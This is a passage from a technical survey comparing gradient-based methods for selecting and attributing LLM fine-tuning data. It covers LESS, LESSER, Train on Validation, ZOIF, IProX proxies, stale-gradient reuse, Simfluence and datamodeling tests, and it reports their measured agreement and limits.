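LESSER and LESS choose very different data. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in either. For selections of 5,000 examples with Llama-2-7B, the similarity averaged 0.037 over five tasks. The two selections therefore shared about 350 examples, while two random selections would share about 127. Yet the test scores of models fine-tuned on the two selections differed by only 1.3 points on average.

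Some of the disagreement comes from LESS's warm-up run, LoRA gradients and Adam conversion, none of which LESSER uses. To isolate the effect of the missing layers, Zhang and colleagues ranked up to 3,000 candidates by output-layer gradients and by full gradients of the same base model. Over 20 combinations of model and task, the median rank correlation was 0.52. Adding the last half of the model's layers raised it only to 0.65, so the full ranking depends on layers throughout much of the network. In 19 of the 20 combinations, however, the candidates that ranked highest by the output layer usually had above-average contributions from the other layers too.

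They then compared the full-model gradients of whole batches of 128 examples. Even two random batches had a median cosine of 0.81, because training on almost any instruction data moves the model in much the same direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtracted the average gradient of a random batch before comparing:

| Batches compared with LESS batches | Median alignment |
|---|---|
| Other batches from the same LESS selection | 0.53 |
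| LESSER | 0.29 |
| RDS+ (hidden states) | 0.03 |
| Random | about 0 |

Averaging can explain how selections with few examples in common produce similar updates. Suppose that each selected example's gradient, after the subtraction, has a part of length 1 in a direction common to both selections and a part of length 10 in its own random direction. The cosine between two examples' gradients is then about 0.01. Averaging over 128 examples keeps the common part at length 1 but shrinks the random part to about 0.9, so the cosine between two such averages is about 0.56.

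The alignment was measured at the base model, before any training on the selected data. This is less of a limitation than it seems, because most of the benefit came early. After 10 of 80 training steps, models trained on LESSER's and LESS's selections had achieved 84 and 82 per cent, respectively, of their largest reduction in query loss, compared with 35 per cent for models trained on random data.

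### Training on the query set instead

The dot product is the same in either order, which suggests a different way to avoid candidate gradients. To first order, a step on the candidate $p$ lowers the loss on the query $q$ by as much as a step on the query lowers the loss on the candidate:

$$\ell(q;\theta)-\ell(q;\theta-\eta g_p)\ \approx\ \eta\, g_q^\top g_p\ \approx\ \ell(p;\theta)-\ell(p;\theta-\eta g_q)$$

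Measuring the left-hand side directly would take a separate training step for every candidate. The right-hand side takes one step on the whole query set, which serves for all candidates, and then a forward pass on each candidate before and after it. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, turned this into a selection method:

1. Set aside a random part of the pool as a base set, and train the model on it for one epoch.
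2. Train a copy of the resulting model for one epoch on the query set, at a tenth of the learning rate.
3. Compute the loss of every remaining candidate under both models. The score is the fall in loss, averaged over the response's tokens.
4. Return to the model from step 1, train it for another epoch on the base set, and repeat steps 2 and 3. Average the scores over the epochs.
5. Sort the candidates into ten groups by length and take the highest scores from each group, because short responses have noisier averages and would otherwise dominate.

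In the main experiments, only half of the selected examples came from the top of the ranking. The other half was a random sample from the base set, included to add diversity.

The two sides of the equation agree only to first order. The error on the left depends on the curvature of the query loss, and the error on the right depends on the curvature of the candidate's loss. According to the published version of the paper (Jain, Sasoglu and Montanari, 2026), the approximation may degrade if the step on the query set is too large, so the method uses a low learning rate there.

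The symmetry also assumes plain gradient descent. In the earlier two-parameter example, Adam's first step on each candidate gave scores of 1 for A and 4 for B. Adam's first step on the query moves both parameters equally. This reverses the ranking, because A, with gradient (2, 0), now scores 2 and B, with gradient (0, 1), scores 1.

Jain and colleagues also analysed a variant in which the effect of the query set carries over into later epochs on the base set. If training on the base set converges to a strict local minimum, the variant's first-order score approaches the influence function, up to a constant factor. The swap still works in that case because the inverse Hessian is symmetric. The simpler version did slightly better in experiments, though.

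They compared the method with LESS on Llama-3-8B in five experiments. The pools had 36,864 examples from one or more of three instruction datasets, and one of those datasets, the target, supplied the query and test sets. With 8,192 selected examples and ten runs per experiment, Train on Validation gave a lower test loss than LESS in four of the five experiments. LESS was slightly better in the other, where the pool contained no data from the target dataset. They measured test loss rather than task accuracy, and their query set had 1,024 examples, compared with the nine to 285 that Xia and colleagues used.

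One version of the score used the absolute change in each token's loss, so a candidate could rank highly because its loss had risen. The derivation predicts that such a candidate would do harm, but this version also beat random selection. The method may therefore work partly by finding examples that resemble the query set in a looser sense.

The method uses only forward passes, but it needs two per candidate in each of four epochs, or eight in total. By the operation counts that Zhang and colleagues used for LESS, that is only about a fifth less computation than four rounds of LoRA gradients with projection. The method also doesn't need a separate gradient for each example, so it can process candidates in ordinary batches and has no gradients to store.

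### Loss difference for preference pairs

For preference pairs, the same method goes by the name of loss difference. It trains a copy of the model on the query pairs and measures how far the DPO loss of each candidate pair falls. To first order, the training step widens the candidate's implicit reward gap by

$$\Delta z_p = \eta\,\beta^2\, d_p^\top \bar d$$

where $d_p$ is the candidate's gradient difference and $\bar d$ is the weighted average gradient difference of the query pairs. The DPO loss then falls by about $\sigma(-z_p)\,\Delta z_p$, which is the learning rate times the influence score of the pair. Loss difference thus includes both the weight and the alignment, without computing the gradient of any candidate.

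If a pair's gap widens by 0.2 after training on the query set, its loss falls by 0.095 when the gap starts at 0 but by only 0.022 when it starts at 2, because the model already separates the two responses well. For a pair with the wrong label, the gap would usually narrow and the loss would rise.

The derivation holds only for small steps of plain gradient descent, so how well loss difference correlates with influence on real preference data has to be measured.

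### Estimating gradients from forward passes

A zeroth-order method estimates a gradient by moving the parameters a little in a random direction and measuring how the loss changes. *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to influence functions. For a random vector $u$ and gradient $g$, the change in loss per unit of movement is about $u^\top g$. Multiplying it by $u$ gives a vector that equals the gradient on average, because $u$ is drawn so that $\mathbb{E}[uu^\top] = I$. With $K$ directions, the estimate takes $K+1$ forward passes, and *ZOIF* uses $K = 30$.

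ZOIF first estimates the average query gradient in this way. It then adjusts that gradient for curvature, either by minimizing an auxiliary function whose solution approximates $H^{-1}g_q$ or by using a cheaper approximation to the inverse Hessian. Finally, it moves the parameters slightly in the resulting direction $v$ and compares each candidate's loss before and after:

$$g_p^\top v \approx \frac{\ell(p;\theta+\alpha v)-\ell(p;\theta)}{\alpha}$$

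If the identity replaces the inverse Hessian, ZOIF makes nearly the same swap as Train on Validation. The sign is reversed because ZOIF moves the parameters up the query gradient, which raises the loss of a helpful candidate. ZOIF uses the 30 random directions only for the query gradient and the curvature, and each candidate takes two forward passes.

ZOIF mainly saves memory. On Llama-2-7B with LoRA, it used 13.0 GB to score candidates, while the version with backward passes used 15.5 GB. Solving for the inverse Hessian by optimization took 13.3 GB instead of 34.4 GB. Total running time was about the same, at 44 hours instead of 43, because the random directions made the early steps much slower. Standard ways to save memory also remove most of ZOIF's advantage. To estimate the query gradient on Llama-3.2-1B, the backward version used 3.91 GB and ZOIF used 2.96 GB. Recomputing some layer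 outputs and moving others off the GPU reduced the backward version's memory use to 3.18 GB, and it still took about a fifth of ZOIF's time for that step.

ZOIF also reproduces the ranking poorly. On Llama-3.2-1B with a reading-comprehension task, He and colleagues selected 10,000 of 200,000 candidates with ZOIF and with the matching backward version. The two selections shared 16 to 27 per cent of their examples, depending on how each handled curvature, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance. Too few random directions can't be the whole explanation, because each of the task's 1,174 query examples had its own 30 directions. As with random projection, the noise in a dot product falls with the square root of the number of directions. The size of the movement also seems to matter, because curvature distorts the estimate when the movement is too large, and rounding errors obscure the change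 in loss when it is too small. In a separate test, all four versions produced their best fine-tuned model with movements ten times the default size.

The selected data still produced fairly good models in some cases. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best ZOIF version averaged 51.97 over three benchmarks, compared with 51.68 for LESS and 49.70 for random selection. On Qwen3-1.7B, random selection averaged 61.07 and beat all four ZOIF versions when the same selection was used for all three benchmarks.

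### Smaller proxy models

A proxy model is a smaller model whose gradients replace those of the target model, the one to be trained. The simplest choice is a smaller member of the same family, such as Llama-3.2-1B for Llama-3.2-3B, but such models come in only a few sizes, and selecting data with their gradients may give a different set than the target's gradients would. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces IProX, a two-stage method that builds the proxy from the target model.

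It begins by replacing each weight matrix $W$ with a product $\hat W$ of two thin matrices. The usual way to do this keeps the entries of $\hat W$ as close as possible to those of $W$. IProX instead minimizes

$$\big\lVert S^{1/2}\,(W-\hat W)\,A^{1/2}\big\rVert^2$$

where $A$ and $S$ are the averages that K-FAC uses, of the layer's inputs and output gradients multiplied by themselves. Errors therefore count most in directions where the inputs are large and the loss is sensitive. In a small network on a synthetic task, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary compression disturbed the influence ranking well before it did much harm to the loss, and that the weighted version preserved the ranking much better.

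The second stage briefly trains the proxy to match the target model's gradients. It also trains the proxy to match the target's output probabilities, which keeps the training stable. The two stages together use 1 per cent of the data.

On Llama-3.2-3B, computing influence took about 90 minutes with the full model and 40 with the 1B model. IProX took 43 to 51 minutes, including the time to build the proxy. The next table gives the average score over three benchmarks after fine-tuning the target model on 5 per cent of the pool, for data chosen by different models:

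| Target model | Chosen by the target | Smaller family member | Smallest IProX proxy | Largest IProX proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.05 | 47.35 | 47.54 | 48.97 |
| Gemma3-4B | 45.16 | 44.12 | 45.65 | 47.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.69 | 63.81 | 64.18 | 65.32 |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.22 | 59.06 | 60.43 | 61.62 |

Larger proxies selected better data in every family, but transfer from small to large models depended heavily on the task. When Llama-3.2-1B was used to choose the data for the 3B model, the score on TyDiQA fell from 43.1 to 38.8, while the scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, fell by less than half a point. The MMLU result is weak evidence that influence transfers across scale, because the MMLU score hardly changed whichever model was used to choose the data. Chen and colleagues think this is because the pool, a set of general instructions called Dolly, contains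 little that would help a model on MMLU.

Compression alone was not enough for good transfer. Without the second stage, the smallest IProX proxy for Llama-3.2-3B led to a TyDiQA score of 35.3, lower than with the ordinary 1B model. Proxy size also has a lower limit. Chen and colleagues leave the input and output layers uncompressed and cite earlier findings that quality drops sharply when the rank of the other matrices falls below about a tenth of the original.

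In three of the four families, the largest IProX proxy chose better data than the target model did. Matching the target's scores more closely could not explain that result. The proxy may remove some noise from the gradients, or the differences may be partly luck.

### Reusing stale gradients

LESS computes every candidate's gradient at four checkpoints. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested how much of this work is necessary. They kept the candidates' gradients from one checkpoint and compared them with query gradients from a later one. The query set is small, so recomputing its gradients takes little time.

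After 40 training steps, the stale ranking had a rank correlation of 0.952 to 0.991 with the fully recomputed one, but it missed 10 to 22 per cent of the examples in the recomputed top tenth. The correlation covers the whole pool, including the many candidates that neither ranking would select, while the selection depends on the order near the cut-off.

Their method, CDIS, recomputes gradients only for the candidates with the highest stale scores. It then fits a straight line from the old scores to the new ones and uses it to adjust the remaining scores. Suppose the lowest true score in the correct selection is 0.50 and no adjusted score is off by more than 0.05. Any candidate with an adjusted score below 0.45 must then have a true score below 0.50, so recomputing only the candidates at 0.45 or above recovers the exact selection. For a selection of the top tenth, recomputing 30 per cent of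 the pool selected the same examples as recomputing everything in all seven settings tested. It also cut gradient time by a factor of 3.5 to 3.6. Recomputing a random 30 per cent recovered only 89 to 92 per cent of the selection.

The method needs one full set of gradients to begin with, so it saves computation only from the second selection onward. Over four checkpoints, it computed 1.9 gradients per example instead of 4. Stale gradients are also less reliable early in training, when the model changes quickly. The recomputed candidates have both an old and a new score, and comparing the two can show when stale gradients are unreliable. When the rank correlation between those scores was below 0.65, recomputing 30 per cent of the gradients recovered less than 95 per cent of the selection.

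Exact recovery did not guarantee a good selection. The pool was half mathematics problems from GSM8K and half Dolly examples, and the target was GSM8K. Taking the highest scores selected only mathematics problems, and models trained on them scored 13 points below models trained on random data. Su and colleagues therefore set quotas by source and prompt length. With quotas, full recomputation reached 55.3 per cent on GSM8K and CDIS reached 51.0 per cent. This 4.3-point gap is about one standard deviation of the scores from retraining on an identical selection, but CDIS also scored lower in every comparison that used several training seeds. In these runs, CDIS had recomputed the highest scores in the whole pool, which left many Dolly examples with old scores. Recomputing the top 30 per cent within each quota group would have matched the full selection more closely.

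### Single examples or the batch update

A stand-in can match the full gradient's scores for single examples, or it can select batches that produce a similar update. Zhang and colleagues argue that agreement matters at the level on which a method acts, which for fine-tuning is the batch. They found a similar pattern in GRACE, which chooses which of several teacher models should supply the responses that train a smaller student. Using output-layer gradients instead of full ones left the ranking of the teachers almost unchanged, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But the two versions' lists of the 64 most central responses had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.12.

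The one-step score is linear, which supports their argument. The predicted effect of a batch is the average of its examples' scores, so errors on single examples matter only if they lower that average. If the approximate and full scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.52, the top examples by approximate score will have an average full score above the pool's mean, by 52 per cent of the margin that the top examples by full score achieve. A stand-in can therefore keep about half of the predicted gain while choosing mostly different examples.

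For data selection, it is therefore better to test a stand-in on the whole batch, provided the selection is large enough for individual errors to average out. This test can also be more direct than a comparison with LESS. Once a stand-in has chosen its examples, we can compute the full gradients of that small subset, average them, and take the dot product with the query gradient, which takes relatively little computation. The result is the predicted drop in query loss, whether or not LESS would have chosen the same data. The test still wouldn't have caught the problem with the all-mathematics selection, because those examples also scored highly with the full gradients.

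Averaging doesn't help find mislabelled pairs or the few passages behind a particular wrong answer. Those tasks depend on how individual examples are ranked, and a rank correlation of 0.52 with the full gradient would put many of the wrong examples at the top.

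## Tests of the prediction itself: scores against measured changes

An approximation that matches the full gradient is of little use if the full gradient poorly predicts what an update does. To test the prediction, researchers have to change the training and measure the effect. Their experiments differ mainly in horizon, the amount of training between the change and the measurement.

### One step, and its effect by the end of the run

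Measuring a one-step effect takes little computation, since it only requires computing the query loss before and after one training step on the candidate. Direct measurements are still rare. The TrackStar experiment took single steps on the top ten sentences for a query but reported the average gain under each scoring rule, which doesn't show how closely the scores tracked the individual gains. In LESSER, Zhang and colleagues define a candidate's usefulness as the actual drop in query loss per unit of distance moved, but estimate it with the cosine.

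*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* comes closest to a direct test. It uses the single-step version of leave-one-out described earlier and compares the measured change in a validation example's final loss with an unrolled estimate. For a training example in the last batch, there are no later steps to unroll, so under plain gradient descent the estimate is the one-step score times the learning rate.

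On two small image networks, the estimates ranked the examples in a batch more accurately when the batch came later in training and when the learning rate was lower. The next table gives rank correlations between estimated and measured effects at the highest and lowest learning rates tested. All the models trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. One estimate assumes plain gradient descent, and the other follows AdamW's steps.

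| Model and data | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
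| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The Llama rows of the table are the most relevant to instruction data. The estimates in those rows were already poor at the highest learning rate listed, and Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their models at 0.00002, more than three times that rate.

For the small network, once the estimate accounted for AdamW, nearly all the remaining error came from treating the change in the parameters as linear. The share of the error due to assuming the wrong optimizer was largest at low learning rates and near the end of the run. Correcting a plain dot product for Adam therefore matters most at short horizons, where the linear approximation works best.

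These tests change one example at a time, whereas someone choosing data wants to know what happens when thousands of examples change at once.

### Simulating a fine-tuning run

Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, tested predictions for every step of a run. A simulator gets a test example's loss before training and the order in which the model will see the training examples. It then has to predict the test example's loss after each step. Their own simulator uses the rule

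$$L_t = \alpha_t L_{t-1} + \beta_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are sums of numbers learned for each example in the batch. The multiplier lets an example's effect depend on what came before. If two examples each halve the loss, the first takes it from 100 to 50 and the second from 50 to 25, whichever order they come in. An additive score such as TracIn gives each example a fixed amount, which amounts to setting $\alpha_t$ to 1.

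For the main comparison, Guu and colleagues used T0, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and trained only a small set of added parameters. Each run used 64 examples drawn from a pool of 100 and went through them four times in batches of four. They did 32 runs, fitted the simulators on 20, tuned them on two and tested them on the other ten. The two tasks were COPA, which involves choosing the more plausible of two alternatives, and RTE, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

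| Simulator | COPA: squared error | COPA: rank correlation | RTE: squared error | RTE: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, 10 checkpoints | 5.87 | 0.45 | 3.32 | 0.04 |
| TracIn, every step | 5.79 | 0.47 | 3.73 | 0.03 |
| Additive, from measured losses | 2.51 | 0.79 | 3.10 | 0.54 |
| Additive and multiplicative | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The second and third rows are the most informative about gradients. Both simulators add up fixed contributions, but TracIn computes them from gradient dot products, while the other fits them to losses measured during training. Using measured losses raised the rank correlation from 0.47 to 0.79 on COPA and from 0.03 to 0.54 on RTE. TracIn did badly even though Guu and colleagues rescaled its curves to fit the true losses as well as possible. Some of its error probably comes from the optimizer, since TracIn assumes plain gradient descent.

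Guu and colleagues compared influence functions with their simulator only in theory. They showed that an influence function is also an additive simulator, but one that assumes a second-order step (a gradient step corrected by the inverse Hessian) at the end of training. They didn't test influence functions experimentally, because first-order methods scale better and a sum over time steps suits the task. Their experiment therefore doesn't measure how well influence functions predict a loss curve.

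The rank correlation measures whether a simulator puts the test examples in the right order by final loss, not whether it ranks the training examples by usefulness. The learned simulators did less well when all the model's parameters were trained, with the full version's correlation ranging from 0.38 to 0.81 over five combinations of model and task. The simulators are also unsuitable for searching a large pool, because they need at least two training steps on an example before they can estimate its effect.

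### Ten bands of data

Nayak and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on groups of examples with better scores leads to a lower query loss. They ranked a pool of instruction data by closeness to the query set, split the ranking into ten bands, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the top 500 examples of each band. They did this for five target tasks and three measures of closeness: LESS gradients, RDS+ hidden states, and the output of a separate sentence encoder.

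Only the gradients predicted query loss consistently. With LESS, the nearest band gave the lowest loss on all five tasks, and the loss rose fairly steadily with distance. The correlation was weak for the other two measures, and the farthest band gave the lowest loss with hidden states on BBH and with the sentence encoder on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with LESSER's output-layer gradients and trained one model per band. On Llama-2-7B, the rank correlation between band and query loss averaged 0.86 over the five tasks. Over four models, the averages were 0.71 for LESSER, 0.89 for LESS and 0.06 for RDS+. With only ten bands, a random ordering would often produce a correlation of ±0.3, so a single task is weak evidence. However, LESSER's correlation was positive in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. The exception was OLMo3-7B on MMLU-Pro, at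 −0.03. LESSER's nearest band also had the lowest loss in 18 of the 20 combinations, which matters more for selection than the order of the distant bands.

These results are much better than the correlations for single examples would suggest. Averaging over 500 examples removes much of the error, and the bands run from the best candidates to the worst, so the differences between them are large. Another reason the test is easier than selection is that it measures the loss on the same query examples that produced the scores. For GSM8K there are only eight of these, and a low loss on them is weak evidence about mathematics in general.

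#### When the loss improves and the score doesn't

On four of the five tasks, examples that LESS rated closer to the query still went with better downstream scores, meaning scores on the task's own test. But in the nearest band, the sentence encoder's examples gave a better downstream score than LESS's on four of the five, despite a much higher query loss. The link between LESS's bands and downstream scores was less consistent on newer models, and when Nayak and colleagues switched the pool to Dolci Instruct. The link between the bands and query loss stayed strong in both cases.

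A test of reasoning or code usually checks only whether the final answer is right, so a model can lower its query loss by imitating the style of the reference responses without solving more problems. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem with MMLU-Pro. Under the usual evaluation without worked examples, many fine-tuned models did not answer in the expected format, and their accuracy depended mainly on format. The researchers therefore switched to prompts with five worked examples.

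The query set may also represent the task badly. Nayak and colleagues prove an upper bound on test loss that contains two distances, one between the selected data and the query set and one between the query set and the test. Selection can reduce only the first. (The proof assumes a simpler kind of loss than the one language models train on, so it is a guide to what can go wrong and not a guarantee.)

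#### Most of the gain comes early

A gradient describes the model at only one point in training, yet it predicts the loss after a whole run. This may be because most of the improvement comes early. In the LESS and LESSER runs described above, over 80 per cent of the best reduction in query loss came in the first 10 of 80 steps, which covered 1,280 examples, or about a quarter of one pass through the 5,000 selected. A score computed at the start therefore has to stay accurate for only a short stretch of training to predict most of the result.

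The percentages are medians over 20 model-task combinations, each relative to that method's own best loss. They don't show that accuracy on the task improves equally early. Still, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* got compatible results when it used its estimates to select data during training. Looking a small or moderate number of steps ahead often worked at least as well as looking ahead to the end of the run, because errors build up over a long horizon.

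### Retraining on random subsets

The linear datamodeling score tests predictions for complete training runs. Draw many random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, train a model on each, and measure its loss on a query $q$. If $s_i$ is the influence score of example $i$ on that query, the predicted benefit of a subset is the sum of its members' scores, and

$$\text{LDS}(q) = \operatorname{rank\ corr}_{j}\Big(\sum_{i \in S_j} s_i,\ -\ell(q;\theta_{S_j})\Big)$$

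Averaging over queries gives the method's score. A perfect ranking of the subsets scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution, measured this for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, with 50 queries and 400 retrained models:

| Method | How it treats the training run | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every step | 0.98 |
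| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Uses one checkpoint and approximate curvature | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses one checkpoint and compressed gradients | 0.18 |

This comparison didn't include plain gradient similarity, but *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* tested it on Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. EK-FAC scored 0.22, and the Bayesian method scored 0.11 after a wide search for good settings. Gradient similarity scored higher than the Bayesian method.

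Neither comparison covers TRAK, a popular method that treats the trained network as a linear model and compresses its gradients by random projection. The Bayesian study left it out because no public version works on large language models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows theoretically that TRAK can be far off about the size of an example's influence and still separate examples with a large influence from those with almost none. A test based on ranks would not penalize the errors in size.

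#### How to read a score of 0.26

Suppose that each example adds a fixed amount $t_i$ to the result and that retraining has no randomness. For random subsets of equal size, the ordinary correlation between the predicted and true sums then exactly equals the correlation between the scores $s_i$ and the true effects $t_i$ across individual examples. Adding up hundreds of scores doesn't hide their errors, because the subsets' true totals differ only through the same small individual effects. A score of 0.26 therefore means roughly that the estimated and true influences have a correlation of 0.26.

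Randomness in training lowers the score further. If half of the variance in loss between the retrained models came from random starting values or the order of the data, even perfect influence scores would reach only √0.5, or about 0.71. Randomness can't be the main problem in the GPT-2 test, since MAGIC reached 0.98 on the same models. *Bergson* reduces this randomness by using a trainer that gives the same result every time for the same settings.

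MAGIC also adds up scores, so its result shows that adding them is not what limits the other methods in this test. MAGIC trains the model, saving what it needs along the way, and then works backwards from the query loss through every update to each example's weight. The other methods lose accuracy because they approximate or leave out what later training does to an example's effect. Part of the gap may also arise because MAGIC predicts the outcome of one particular run, including the effect of when each example appeared, which a method that uses a single checkpoint cannot account for.

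MAGIC can score only examples that the model has trained on, so using it to select data from a large pool would require training on the entire pool first. Another limitation is that the linear datamodeling score tests random subsets, while selection produces very unusual ones. A random half of the data usually keeps at least one copy of anything that appears many times, but a selected subset may consist largely of near copies, and the sum of their scores can then be far too high.

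Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 130 million tokens, most of them about hazardous biology, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that helped it most on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10 per cent of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, while removing a random 10 per cent raised it by 0.003. This confirms that the top tokens mattered as a group, but the only comparison was with random removal, so a simple keyword filter might have done well too.

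### Why single examples are so hard to test

Chance variation between runs limits tests of single examples far more than tests of groups. Suppose that removing one example raises the query loss by 0.001 and that the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. To measure the effect with a standard error of half its size, we would need 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. If a hundred such examples have effects that add up, removing all of them raises the loss by 0.1, which we could detect by comparing one run with the group and one without it.

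Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured how small the effect of removing training data becomes as the dataset grows. They worked with diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. For each generated image, they measured the largest change that leaving out any one unit of the training data could cause, given the same prompt and random noise. They call this change the counterfactual radius. A unit was a single training image, all the images of one person, or all the work of one artist.

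Retraining for every unit would have taken far too long, so they built each model as an ensemble that averages the outputs of components trained separately on different parts of the data. To remove a unit, they dropped every component that had trained on it. They assigned the data so that each of the other units was still used to train at least one remaining component. The number of components needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of units.

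They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven collections. The average radius fell as a power of the number of training images, whether they measured the change in pixels or in image content, though the fit was looser for content. The same happened when the units were people or artists. In a test with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images were identical whichever unit was missing. In most other cases the change was small but not exactly zero.

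Dai and Gifford found that the radius fell as a dataset of digits grew from 256 to 8,192 images, even when each removal took out the same share of the data. They kept the share constant by dividing the digits into 96 units, so the fact that one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset does not fully explain the shrinking effect. They also checked the ensembles against ordinary retraining on 256 and 1,024 digits, which took 1,282 models, and again found a smaller radius for the larger set.

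Visual resemblance can therefore be misleading. One model, trained on 1,336 artworks, generated an image that most closely matched a 15th-century painting, possibly by Robert Campin. Without Campin's work in the training data, the model generated a very different image. Another model, trained on 50,000 artworks, generated an image closest to a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work from the training data left the image largely unchanged.

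The experiments didn't test gradient scores. Dai and Gifford expect the same decay in other kinds of model but haven't shown it, and they note that a large model can still occasionally copy a training image almost exactly. They suspect the decay occurs because large datasets contain a lot of redundant material. If so, it limits every attribution method, because even a perfect estimate of most leave-one-out effects would be close to zero. The problem is smaller for data selection, which chooses large groups, and Dai and Gifford say their result doesn't rule out attribution to groups.

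### From documents to regions of a corpus

The same difficulty arises with pretraining data, where retraining many times is impractical. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used TrackStar to trace which parts of a pretraining corpus support social reasoning and which support science and mathematics in OLMo3-7B. They scored 5.7 million documents but found the scores of single documents too noisy to answer the question, so they sorted the documents into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and averaged the scores within each bin.

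Averaging over about 10,000 documents per bin makes independent errors about 100 times smaller, but it doesn't reduce errors that the documents in a bin share, for example if a similar layout or vocabulary affects their gradients. Literature and texts on social life scored positively for SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, and negatively for three tests of science and general knowledge. But the highest-scoring bin for SocialIQA was customer-support text about literature, an odd result that suggests something other than social content may have raised its score.

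To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which trains a finished model to do worse on chosen documents. For each topic, they compared forgetting the documents with the highest scores with forgetting random documents on the same topic:

| Test | Extra damage from forgetting high-scoring documents |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Clear |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | Weak; depends on the statistical test |
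| MMLU, social sciences | Not significant |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | None; slightly less damage than random documents |

Random documents from the same topic are a strict control, because the scores can't beat them merely by finding the right subject. The scores clearly did better than this control on one of four tests. The failures may not all be due to inaccurate scores, since the query gradients came from the instruction-tuned version of the model while the unlearning used the base model, and a score could be accurate for only one of them.

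Bins are not always better than documents, and even a single document can be too large a unit to score. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the 10 per cent of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Dropping half of them cut it by 33 per cent but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text. The document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues scored tokens instead and discouraged the model from learning the worst clusters, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Much of the trouble was therefore the size of the unit, though the first result alone would have suggested that influence scores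 had failed.

Unlearning has limits as a substitute for retraining. It can suppress an ability without removing it, in which case training on unrelated facts brings the ability back. It can also damage related knowledge. Finally, it tests whether a trained model depends on certain documents, whereas someone selecting data wants to know what more documents of that kind would add. A model that has already learned all it can from a set of documents may depend on them heavily but gain nothing from training on more like them.

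## Datasets where the right answer is known

Retraining and unlearning can show that a group of examples mattered, but not which of their features caused their high scores. An example may score well for a mathematics query because it contains useful mathematics, or just because it ends in a number, as the query does. Such features usually occur together in ordinary data, so several research groups have built datasets in which they vary one feature and hold the other fixed, or in which they know which examples have the property being studied.

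### Task or answer format

Xia and colleagues wrote that LESS finds data that "exemplifies the necessary reasoning skills" rather than data that only resembles the query on the surface. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They point out that ordinary benchmarks can't settle the question because tests of factual knowledge tend to be multiple choice, so the same examples would score highly whether the score matches format or knowledge.

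The datasets combine five benchmarks with seven answer formats. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science, and predicting the output of code. The formats fall into three classes. In two formats, the model judges a proposed answer (True/False or Yes/No). In four, it picks one of four options, labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4. In the last, it writes the answer in JSON, a structured data format. Rewriting each benchmark's questions in every format gave 35 datasets, and 64 examples were used from each.

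For every example they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer. They left out the input and output layers, so that shared vocabulary couldn't make two gradients similar. To compare datasets $A$ and $B$, they averaged the cosine over all pairs of examples, one from each. Noise in single gradients dilutes this average $\hat c(A,B)$, so they corrected it:

$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}}$$

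Here $c_A$ is the average cosine between different examples within $A$. If the average cosine is 0.1 between two datasets and 0.25 within each, the corrected alignment is 0.4.

Datasets with different tasks in the same format had an alignment of about 0.4, averaged over eight models from four families. Datasets with the same task in different format classes had an alignment of about 0, no higher than datasets that shared neither. The ordering was the same at the earliest pretraining checkpoints, after instruction tuning, and in models from 1 to 13 billion parameters.

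The result applies most clearly to very short answers. In six of the seven formats the answer is a single word, letter or digit, whereas about two-thirds of the responses in the LESS pool are long. Each comparison also averages over 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of examples, and at most 64 of them match a question with the same question in another format. If the gradients in those few pairs aligned because they draw on the same fact, the average would hardly change. The gradients evidently share no direction for "mathematics" or "science" across formats, but they may still reflect particular facts.

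#### Why format can lower the loss

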